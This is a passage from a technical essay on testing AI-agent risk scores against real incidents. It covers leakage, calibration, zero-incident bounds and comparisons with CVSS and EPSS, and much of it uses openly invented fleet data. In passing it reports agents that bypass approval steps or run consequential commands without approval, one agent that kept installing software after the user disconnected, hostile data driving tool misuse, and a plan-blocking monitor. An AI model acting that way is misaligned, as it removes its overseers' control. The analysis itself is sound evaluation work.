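The last column covers a different population from the first because the full catalogue also includes records in which no generative system itself acted. The fourth column avoids this problem by standardising the 336 records to their own mix of disclosure classes. Kumar and colleagues do not report this calculation, but it follows from their published counts. Some of the cells are too small for a precise estimate, as they note. The copilots' 28% is based on one attack and one safety failure. For assistants, changing the outcome of a single attack record would move the share from 23% to 18% or 29%. Fully autonomous agents still have the highest share, but 6 of their 32 percentage points come from two records.

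Standardising by class of disclosure can't show that autonomy is harmless either. A mistake that harms nobody rarely becomes public as a safety failure, so the class depends partly on the harm itself. Comparing records within each class could therefore hide a real effect of autonomy.

The argument also relies on the harmful share of records as a stand-in for the rate of harm per run, but the registry has no run counts. If incidents were equally likely to become public for both groups and assistants had completed ten times as many runs as fully autonomous agents, the autonomous agents' rate would be about 46 times that of assistants. If the autonomous agents had instead completed ten times as many runs, their rate would be less than half that of assistants.

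Another assumption is that assessors could have known the autonomy rating before the event. An index has to rate autonomy in advance, from the agent's settings, but Kumar and colleagues label the highest level of independent action the agent showed during the event. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. If an agent bypasses its approval step and causes damage, this label may be higher than a rating based on its settings, which would make autonomy look more predictive than it was.

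Autonomous agents may also have more powerful tools. Autonomy could still help rank agents by risk even if it doesn't cause harm, but a company that adds an approval step needs to know whether it does. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that autonomy causes harm, and they state that their registry does not support deployment-risk scores. Autonomy may well predict harm, but showing this requires incident rates per run for agents whose settings were recorded beforehand.

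### Scores that already contain the incidents

Leakage occurs when information about the outcome enters the score before the test. This can happen with AIRQ because a documented incident or a serious catalogued vulnerability adds 2.0 to an attack-surface factor.

Suppose ten hypothetical agents have identical designs and are each rated 3 on all ten attack-surface factors. Each then has an attack surface (A) of 6.0, which Adversa AI labels high risk. During the year, two of them suffer incidents in which hostile external data leads to the misuse of tools. A rater who scores the agents in December adds 2.0 to the two factors involved, which raises A for those two agents to 7.16, or critical risk. The December scores have an AUROC of 1 against the year's incidents. But all ten agents had the same score in January, so the January scores could not have been used to predict which two would fail,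 and their AUROC is 0.5.

Published exploits cause a related problem. Popular products attract more research and so receive more penalties, although published tests can also raise their defence ratings. If journalists also report more failures of popular products, scores and incident counts will rise together even if the index measures only popularity. Using only later incidents does not remove this bias. A company can reduce it by testing the index on its own agents, with its own logs and run counts.

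Leakage can also enter through a statistical model. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describes IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's proprietary score for software flaws. Its developers fitted the model to predict whether a flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used. The paper reports that the score identified 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in that catalogue. Unless the developers kept those flaws out of the fitting data, this figure measures how well the model fits known cases rather than how well it predicts new ones.

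The remedy is to fix the rubric, score every agent on one date, store the results and count only incidents that begin afterwards. The company also keeps agents without incidents in the data and waits for late reports before closing the count. Past incidents can't be used to test the index, but they can remain an input to it, because a product that attackers have breached once may be an easier target the next time.

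Even a test with frozen scores can mislead if the company acts on the scores. Suppose the company adds safeguards to its high-band agents right after scoring, and this cuts their incidents from six to three. The AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.69 and the rate ratio between the high and low bands falls from 12 to 6, so the index looks worse because the company used it well. Assessors should record every change made after the scoring date and analyse the runs before and after each change separately.

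### How CVSS and EPSS compared with observed exploitation

Researchers have run such tests on software vulnerabilities. CVSS grades severity, but organisations have long used it to decide what to fix. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) notes that the payment card industry's security standard required firms to fix flaws scoring above 4.0, and that a 2019 US directive told federal agencies to fix those rated high or critical. These rules make sense only if attackers tend to use high-scoring flaws.

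In an early test, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the CVSS scores of 49,599 flaws with a list of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use.

| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Flaws seen in attacks | Share seen in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
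| 9 or higher | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |

These counts imply an AUROC of about 0.70 and a ratio of 7 between the top and bottom groups, so CVSS discriminated to some extent. But a rule of fixing every flaw that scored 6 or higher would have had a recall of 79% and a precision of only 3.6%. Even in the top group, more than 90% of the flaws had no attacks in Symantec's records.

Some of the differences between groups could come from the age or type of the software, since Symantec may not detect attacks on old or rare products. Allodi and Massacci therefore also used a case-control design, comparing the exploited flaws with samples of similar ones. They estimated that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone reduces risk by about 3%, while also considering whether an exploit is public or on sale in criminal markets reduces it by up to 60%.

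EPSS extends this approach by learning from past attacks. Jacobs and colleagues built the first version using 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within twelve months. The strongest warning sign was a ready-made attack tool. Attackers exploited 37.1% of the 283 flaws that had one, about ten times the overall rate. The model combined 16 such properties, including the vendor and the type of flaw.

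In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version with frozen scores. They trained the model on data up to 31 October 2022, scored all published flaws as they stood on 1 December, and counted exploitation over the next 30 days. The inputs included whether a flaw was already in the KEV catalogue, which is legitimate because the test counted only later activity.

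Jacobs and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. A random ranking would score about 0.04 here, the share of flaws that attackers exploit. CVSS scored 0.051, and the three versions of EPSS scored 0.300, 0.429 and 0.780. Jacobs and colleagues preferred this measure to AUROC, which can mislead when exploited flaws are rare. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that the first EPSS model had earlier achieved an AUROC of 0.838, which looks much better than 0.300. The two results come from different data and time windows, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap.

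The table compares rules for choosing which flaws to fix, using exploitation in December 2022.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, same effort | About 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Listed in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Included in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

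To fix 82% of the exploited flaws, a firm would have to fix 58.1% of all flaws if it prioritized them by CVSS, but 7.3% if it used the third version of EPSS.

This is strong evidence that EPSS ranks flaws by exploitation better than CVSS does, though it comes from EPSS's developers and covers one month. The outcome counts any recorded attempt, even one that failed or targeted a machine without the flaw. The sensors mostly monitor network traffic and detect only attacks that match descriptions written in advance. A model trained on data from these sensors can partly learn which flaws they are able to detect, and this will raise its score on a test that uses the same sensors.

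*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is less favourable to EPSS. It checks the monthly EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws before they were listed in the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9% ever reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score at all. The missing scores are a serious limitation for anyone who relies on EPSS for early warning. The 19.9% figure is weaker evidence against EPSS, because it is the recall at a single high cut-off. The rule that reached 82% recall in 2022 used a cut-off of 0.088. The study also can't measure discrimination, because its sample includes only exploited flaws and so can't show whether unexploited ones scored lower.

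The same paper's data on 600 Microsoft flaws show that CVSS can look better than EPSS on recall alone. Attackers had exploited 13 of the 600. Of those 13, 12 had a CVSS score of 7 or higher, but so did more than half of the 600, so the precision was below 4%. If the EPSS scale is divided into ten equal bands, the three highest bands that contained any flaws held four in total. Attackers had exploited one of the four, which gives a precision of 25% and a recall of 8%. These percentages are rough because only 13 flaws had been exploited, and some of the attacks may have happened before the date of the EPSS scores.

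### The nearest tests of agent indices

None of the evidence for agent indices discussed so far compares scores fixed in advance with incidents counted later. The closest case is the skills benchmark by Hossain and colleagues. In a set of 100 skills, their method flagged all 78 malicious ones and none of the 22 benign ones.

This result is only weak evidence about incidents. The benchmark tests whether a skill is malicious, while an incident also requires someone to install the skill and an agent to act on it. The benign skills are defined as those with no sign of seven categories of vulnerability, and the method looks for the same seven, so part of the separation follows from the definition. The result also depends on which model does the rating. If the comparison of rater models described earlier used the same 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% of them must have flagged at least 17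 of the 22 benign ones.

The benchmark's mix of skills makes a scanner's precision look higher than it would be in use. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious skill and wrongly flags 1 benign skill in 22. On the benchmark, 78 of its 79 alarms would be correct, a precision of 99%. In a marketplace where 2% of skills are malicious, its precision would be about 31%. The 2% figure is realistic, since one campaign placed 1,184 malicious skills in a marketplace whose platform hosts more than 60,000.

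Hossain and colleagues also ran skills in a sandbox and compared the number of attacks involving each tool with how often the agent used it. Read-only tools produced almost no confirmed attacks despite heavy use, while tools that write files, run commands, install software or start other agents produced nearly all of them. This supports the weight that indices give to powerful tools, even after accounting for how often each tool is used. But the researchers supplied hostile prompts, and some of their attack categories almost require a particular tool, as an unsafe file operation usually needs one that can write files. Repeated attempts also inflate the counts. In one session, the agent kept trying to install software after the user had disconnected.

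The main obstacle to an EPSS-style test for agents is the lack of data. The third version of EPSS drew on 6.4 million observations of attacks on 12,243 flaws. The agent registry has 184 records of realised harm, only 81 of which involve a generative system that itself acted, and it does not record how many times agents were run. A company can still run a small version of the test on its own agents, and it should compare the index with simple rules, as Jacobs and colleagues did with KEV and Metasploit. If an index with dozens of ratings finds no more incidents than a rule such as "examine every agent that can send data outside the company", the extra ratings do not help the company choose which agents to examine.

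## Whether predicted incident rates match observed ones (calibration)

An organisation can test calibration only after mapping each score or band to an incident rate, such as 4 incidents per 100,000 runs. Nobody has stated which rate an AIVSS score of 7.4 stands for, so the score is not a prediction of how often an agent will cause harm.

A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a score a probability either. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) has a language model score each tool call on such a scale and describes scores from 0.6 to 0.85 as "risky operations with significant potential consequences". This description doesn't imply that 70% of calls scored 0.7 go wrong. Verbal labels have the same problem. *AgentRiskBOM* compares its score with a second formula that uses different weights. The two formulas rank agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but agree on which of five labels to assign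 in only 46% of cases.

### Expected and observed incidents

Suppose that before the year began, the company with the invented fleet had predicted 2, 4 and 10 incidents per 100,000 runs for its three bands. Multiplying each band's rate by its number of runs gives its expected incidents.

| Band (invented data) | Runs | Predicted rate per 100,000 | Expected incidents | Observed incidents | Expected ÷ observed |
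|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600,000 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 300,000 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| High | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 34 | 15 | 2.3 |

The map ranks the bands correctly, so the AUROC is still 0.74, but it predicts 34 incidents where 15 occurred. If the predictions were right and incidents were independent, a year with 15 or fewer incidents would occur only about once in 5,000 years. The overestimate is largest for low-band agents, whose premiums would be four times the cost of their claims.

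Calibration in the large compares the total predicted with the total observed, here 34 with 15. Some researchers use the difference between the averages instead. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), for example, subtracts the actual success rate from the mean success estimate. Three models estimated how likely agents were to complete each of 100 programming tasks, and all three were overconfident.

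The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out correctly. To find it, an analyst fits

log(observed odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

where b is the slope. For incidents this rare, odds and rates are practically equal. A slope of 1 means that predicted differences between agents match the real ones in proportion. Below 1, the predictions exaggerate the differences, and above 1 they understate them. In the fleet, the map predicts five times as many incidents per run in the high band as in the low band, but the observed ratio is 12. The fitted slope is about 1.5, though 15 incidents can't determine it precisely.

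A reliability diagram shows both kinds of error. It plots the predicted rate for each group of runs on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so perfectly calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal. The fleet's three points, (2, 0.5), (4, 2) and (10, 6), are all below the diagonal. For rare incidents, both axes should be logarithmic, because on linear axes from 0 to 100% all three points would be crowded into the bottom-left corner.

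### Why ECE and the Brier score look excellent for rare events

Two other measures condense calibration into one number. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |observed rate in bin − mean predicted rate in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise:

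Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. With the three bands as bins, the fleet's ECE is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.9 incidents per 100,000 runs, or 0.000019. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes GPT-4.1's estimates on a tool-use benchmark as "well-calibrated across all bins" with an ECE of 0.115. An error of that size is reasonable when success is common, but in a forecast for the fleet it would be more than 7,000 times the incident rate.

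A forecast that no run will ever cause an incident is useless, but it has a lower ECE (0.000015) than the company's map. Its Brier score is also 0.000015, the same as the map's to four significant figures. Forecasting the exact observed rate for every band would lower the Brier score by only 0.003%. Nearly all runs are harmless, so any forecast close to zero is nearly right about them, and each of the 15 incidents adds almost exactly 1 to the sum of squared errors whether the forecast was 2 or 10 per 100,000.

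The choice of bins can hide errors too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, which suits success rates, but all of the fleet's million runs would fall in the lowest bin, from 0 to 10%. An overestimate for one band could then cancel an underestimate for another. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) instead uses bins with roughly equal numbers of runs.

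For rare incidents, expected and observed counts in each band and a comparison with a simple forecast are more informative. For example, a company could predict last year's overall rate for every agent. If that rate were 1.5 per 100,000, the expected count would be exactly 15 incidents and the ECE would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated without showing which cases are riskier.

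Researchers sometimes confuse calibration with ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) captions a chart "More experience, better calibration", but the chart plots AUROC, which measures ranking and would stay the same if every predicted rate doubled. Improving the ranking can even worsen calibration. *STARS* (2026), which scores the risk of calls to agent skills, combines a fixed score for each skill with a score for the specific request. Giving the request score more weight often helps a reviewer with limited time find more high-risk calls, but it can make calibration worse.

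### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If a score ranks agents well but predicts the wrong rates, an organisation can keep the score and refit the map. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve that has two parameters:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

where s is the score and p the calibrated probability. The analyst

1. sets aside runs that played no part in building the score;
2. records the score and outcome of each;
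3. chooses the a and b that make those outcomes most probable;
4. freezes both values and tests the resulting probabilities on further runs.

*LProp* (2026) follows this procedure for question-answering agents, fitting each curve to between 103 and 123 examples. It requires *a* to be positive, so a higher score always gives a higher probability, and the ranking and AUROC stay the same. A sample of this size is workable when failures are common, but at the fleet's rate, 120 runs would have only a 0.2% chance of containing an incident.

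Isotonic regression assumes only that the incident rate never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts the runs by score and starts with the observed rate at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower rate than the score below it, the analyst merges the two groups and gives both their combined rate, repeating this until no reversals remain. For example, if the fleet's medium band had had one incident instead of six, its rate of 0.33 per 100,000 would be below the low band's 0.5. The method would then merge the bands and assign both a rate of 0.44, from 4 incidents in 900,000 runs. Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

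The table shows these methods applied to the fleet's 15 observed incidents. The multiplier scales every predicted rate by 15/34. For Platt scaling, s is the logarithm of the predicted odds.

| Band (invented data) | Observed incidents | Original map | One multiplier | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 12 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6 |
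| High | 6 | 10 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| All | 15 | 34 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A single multiplier corrects the total but leaves the predicted rate too high in the low band and too low in the high band. Platt scaling corrects the total and most of the error in the spread between bands. Isotonic regression matches every band exactly, but only because it copies the observed rates. If the low band had had no incidents, it would have predicted a rate of zero there. Each correction should be judged by how well it predicts the following year's incident rates.

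Recalibration can improve ECE far more than the Brier score. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated agents' tool calls and fitted an isotonic map to 40,000 actions in each of 20 repetitions. The map lowered ECE by 94.5% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Much of the Brier score comes from chance, which recalibration cannot remove. If 20% of actions fail and the forecast for each is 20%, the ECE is zero but the Brier score is 0.16.

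### NEXUS, a calibrated score for an agent's plans

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, apply both methods to a risk score for tool-using agents. NEXUS is a monitor that examines an agent's plan, an ordered list of tool calls, before any of them runs. Its score uses nine features:

- the number of steps;
- the numbers of file, database and network steps (three features);
- whether any step is irreversible;
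- whether any step involves sensitive data;
- whether any step deletes something;
- the total estimated cost;
- the number of different tool categories.

The team rescaled each feature to a common mean and spread, then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1. The data were 428 labelled plans, 420 from templates and 8 from real use.

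| Version of the score | ECE (15 bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues used Platt scaling, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of about 6.5. They say they chose it partly because it has the lowest ECE, but isotonic regression's ECE was slightly lower in their own results. Their other reason, that isotonic regression is more likely to overfit a small calibration set, is sounder.

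The dataset has only 428 plans, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of how they were split. It describes a 70/15/15 split into training, validation and test plans, which would leave 64 for the test, but then gives sizes of 300, 63 and 128, which add up to 491. Its notes on the released data describe 300 plans for training and 128 for testing, with the 300 divided into 240 to fit the regression and 60 to fit the calibration curve. These numbers add up to 428 but leave no separate validation set. About a dozen of the 60 calibration plans would be safe. The test set has 103 unsafe plans and 25 safe ones, or fewer than nine plans per bin on average. An ECE of 0.013 across 128 plans amounts to a total discrepancy of 1.7 plans, and changing a single label could move the ECE by 0.008.

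The published figures also conflict. When NEXUS flags plans using only the calibrated score, with a cut-off of 0.70, it catches 39 of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. These plans alone would make the Brier score at least 64 × 0.09 ÷ 128 = 0.045, which is above the reported 0.041. Either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different versions of the score.

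NEXUS uses the score mainly to choose between blocking a plan and asking the user. It blocks any plan with two or more critical rule violations. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks for confirmation. If no rule fires, it still asks for confirmation when the score is at least 0.70. Adding the score to the rules moved 35 of the 128 test plans from confirmation to a block. All 35 blocks matched the labels, and the share of correct interventions rose from 36.7% to 64.1%.

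The paper gives two accounts of how the team chose these thresholds. According to one passage, 0.75 and 0.70 came from the validation plans, but according to another, 0.30 and 0.10 did best on those plans. The two pairs reportedly led to the right intervention for 66.7% and 65.1% of test plans. Those percentages match 42 and 41 plans out of 63, but no whole number out of 128, so the pairs appear to differ by one plan in a set of 63.

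At best, the calibration shows that the score matches the share of plans labeled unsafe among plans built from these templates. It doesn't establish an incident rate in deployment, where the mix of plans will be different. About 80% of the test plans are unsafe, so a score of 0.75 is slightly below the benchmark's average. If only 1% of plans in use were unsafe, and safe and unsafe plans kept the same score distributions, a plan that scored 0.75 would have a 0.7% chance of being unsafe. Those distributions could also change. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful and benign requests, both kinds of request often involve the same tools, and NEXUS does no better with the score than with its rules alone.

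A plan labeled "unsafe" may also cause no harm, because it might fail or the payments database might reject it. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues treat results on their own templates as upper bounds and leave tests on ordinary agent logs to future work.

### Scores calibrated on real agent runs

Several 2026 studies use runs by real agents, but most predict whether the agent completes its task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closer to a risk index in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They rate each action on irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing and how clearly a loss could be attributed to the agent. They combine the ratings into a score R for the run, giving extra weight to its riskiest actions, and convert R into a failure probability with a two-parameter curve like Platt's.

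On 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a set of synthetic software problems, the score had an AUROC of 0.637. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. AUROC measures how well a score ranks runs, so these figures don't show whether runs with a predicted failure probability of 20% fail 20% of the time. With the curve's default settings, a run that only reads data has a predicted failure probability of 4.7%, about 3,000 times the fleet's incident rate. This may be plausible if failure means an unfinished task, but it would be far too high if failure means harm.

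Xu and colleagues also found that the relationship between risky actions and task failure can reverse. In the coding runs, failure tends to go with risky actions. In a customer service benchmark, a run may fail because company policy stops the agent from acting, so runs with fewer risky actions can fail more often. A curve fitted to those failures could have a negative slope and would rank the most cautious runs as the riskiest. An organisation that wants to predict harm should therefore not calibrate its index on unfinished tasks.

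Calibrating predictions for individual steps does not ensure that predictions for whole runs are calibrated. If each of ten steps independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the run has a 9.6% chance, so using the average step prediction of 1% for the run would understate its risk. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends assessing whole runs because one bad step can ruin a run however reliable the others are. Treating each step as a separate observation also makes a sample look larger than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, all steps of a run share its outcome, so 100 runs of 20 steps contain 100 outcomes rather than 2,000. The paper notes that its intervals for individual steps are therefore too narrow.

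"Calibration" in this literature can also mean choosing a cut-off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a language model to score risky actions from 0 to 100 and selects the score above which a person must approve an action. It bases this cut-off on 125 actions that one author labelled by hand, so the cut-off reflects that author's judgement about when to ask for approval. A score of 60, for example, still does not correspond to any particular incident rate.

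None of these studies compares predicted rates of harm with incidents in production logs. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies conformal risk control (a method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit), also used no private production traffic. A company that runs agents has the necessary logs, but at the fleet's incident rate it would record only about one incident per 67,000 runs.

### Calibrating the size of losses

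An index can badly misestimate losses even when it predicts the number of incidents correctly. Suppose the company had predicted 15 incidents at €40 each, the cost of a wrong payment date, for a total of €600. If 14 were wrong dates and one was a €40,000 leak, the actual loss would be €40,560, about 68 times the prediction.

An index's predicted losses can be tested only if it reports severity separately from likelihood. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to give an agent's actions a single safety score from 0 to 3 that reflects both. A middle score could mean that minor harm is likely or that severe harm is possible but unlikely, so the score can't be checked against either the number of incidents or the losses they cause.

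Severity ratings that leave out likelihood are also uncertain. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools from 1 to 5 by the potential consequences of giving an agent access to them. A researcher who had not seen the ratings rated 150 of the tools and gave the same level to 60% of them. Most disagreements of two or more levels involved tools with loosely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher considered more dangerous than the original ratings indicated.

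Insurers usually look at two quantities. Expected loss is the average over all cases, and tail loss is the average over the worst few per cent, often the worst 5%. Xu and colleagues calculate both for a coding agent that repairs a date parser and then runs a migration on a live customer database without a trial run. They put the chance of failure at 22.1% and the loss at $29,200, so the expected loss is

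0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453

Their premium is this amount plus 5%, plus 30% of the tail loss and $50 for administration. With a tail loss of $18,327, the premium is $12,324.

That tail loss is too low by the usual definition, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. Of 1,000 such runs, 221 would fail, so the worst 50 would all be failures and would lose $29,200 each on average. If losses varied around that figure, the average for the worst 50 would be higher. Using $29,200 raises the premium to $15,586. For rare incidents, an insurer should calculate tail loss over a year's use of the fleet, because almost all of the worst 5% of individual runs would be harmless.

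The $29,200 is itself an assumption. Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims, so they set losses by written rules and used 31 public cases to judge the scale of those losses. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules' logic but, as the team says, not the size of the losses. In a simulated portfolio, their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the simulator generated each run's risk features from that run's true failure probability, which made the probability much easier to recover than it would be from real logs.

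Even rough severity estimates can help direct safeguards. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which actions to check with the same computing budget. Ranking actions by failure probability left 14.75% of runs with a harmful side effect. Ranking them by probability times consequence left 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person for approval instead of 6.9%. The simulation used assumed values for how well each check works, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

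Losses are harder to calibrate than frequencies because one large incident can dominate the total, as the leak does above. Past losses may also be a poor basis for predicting future ones. Trout and colleagues think the most severe AI incidents are getting worse, and contrast an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They also report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defective model could cause losses at many companies at once. An insurer could therefore estimate the expected loss for every agent correctly and still hold too little money to cover a year when many agents fail together.

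## What can be concluded from few or no incidents

At least 85 of the 100 agents in the invented fleet had no incidents during the year. A clean record sets an upper limit on an agent's incident rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how many runs the agent completed and whether those runs were independent, and it is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

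Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in an incident, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance that N runs all pass without one is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For an agent with 10,000 clean runs in a year, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000. That is five times the rate observed in the fleet's high band, so a clean year can't even show that an agent is safer than the high band. Lowering the bound to the low band's rate of 0.5 per 100,000 would take 600,000 clean runs, or sixty years at the same pace.

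Each incident raises the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. At 95% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one incident and 6.3 after two. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a simulated control task, where showing that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

A 95% upper bound is sometimes wrong. In a simulation in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), 256 trials of one kind of task produced no successes, although the exact probability of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.17%, which is below the true probability. The chance of seeing no successes in 256 trials was 2.5%.

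The rule also assumes that the tester fixed N in advance. A team that wants 3,000 clean runs and restarts the count after every failure will eventually get them, even if the agent is unreliable. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop. It limits the probability that the next run fails in a way not seen before, because developers can usually prepare for failures they already know. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If the fleet's 15 incidents were of eight types, five of which had occurred only once, the estimate would be 5 per million runs, a third of the fleet's incident rate.

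The rule-of-three bound makes a poor risk score because, among agents with no incidents, it ranks the least-used as the riskiest. An agent with 1,000 clean runs has a bound of 300 incidents per 100,000 runs, while one with 10,000 has a bound of 30. Combining bounds can also greatly overstate risk. At least 57 agents in the low band have a clean record and a bound of 30 each, but the band as a whole had 0.5 incidents per 100,000 runs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism and that using them in comparisons can make assessments incoherent.

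Readers can't apply the rule to a published failure rate of 0% if they don't know the number of trials. It could mean 0 failures in 20 trials, which leaves a true failure rate of up to 14% possible, or 4 failures in 1,000 trials, rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers also count different things. One result covered repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

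### Which bands of the fleet can be told apart

When there are some incidents, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives an exact interval for the rate.

| Band (invented data) | Incidents | Runs | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 600,000 | 0.5 | 0.10–1.46 |
| Medium | 6 | 300,000 | 2.0 | 0.73–4.35 |
| High | 6 | 100,000 | 6.0 | 2.2–13.1 |

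The upper end of the interval for the low band is 1.46 incidents per 100,000. At that rate, the company would have expected 8.8 incidents, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been only 2.5%.

The incident rate is clearly higher in the high band than in the low band. The high band had one-seventh of their combined runs but six of their nine incidents. If the two bands had the same true rate, the chance of the high band having six or more of the nine would be about 1 in 2,000. The size of the difference is uncertain. The observed ratio of the rates is 12, but its 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 74.

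The medium band's interval overlaps both of the others. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If the low and medium bands had equal rates, a split at least this favourable to the index would occur 4% of the time. For the medium and high bands, it would occur 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the order is right, and neither difference would be significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

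The company can work out beforehand how many incidents a comparison needs. Let a and b be the expected numbers of incidents in two groups and r the ratio of their rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, approximately

1/a + 1/b = (ln r ÷ 2.8)²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). If one group has twice the rate of the other and both have the same number of runs, then b = 2a, which gives about 25 incidents in one group and 49 in the other. At the low band's rate, 25 incidents take 5 million runs, or more than eight years of that band's work. A fourfold difference takes only about 5 and 20 incidents. An index with three widely spaced bands is therefore much easier to test than one with ten narrow ones.

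### Runs that share a model or a fault

These intervals assume that incidents occur independently. Suppose a single faulty update caused all six incidents in the high band. The company then observed only one fault, and the 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6. If every such fault causes six incidents, the band's rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 33 per 100,000 runs, and the company can no longer distinguish the high band from the low one.

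Agents are likely to share faults because many run on the same few models, and using different models doesn't fully solve this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 versions of a program using different combinations of harness, model and programming language. Across a million test cases, versions failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

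Incident records can also depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues estimated the share of records with realised harm among 336 registry records in which a generative system acted. The interval was 20–29% when they treated the records as independent, but widened to 15–38% when they resampled whole sources instead of single records.

Repeating the same test tasks creates a similar illusion of precision. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, consider M tasks that an agent attempts N times each. The variance of the average success rate is

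(τ² + σ²/N) ÷ M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and σ² is the average variance of single attempts at a task. More attempts shrink only the second term. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at three-quarters of the tasks and on 80% at the rest. With ten attempts per task, someone who counted all attempts as independent would report a standard error about half as large as the correct one.

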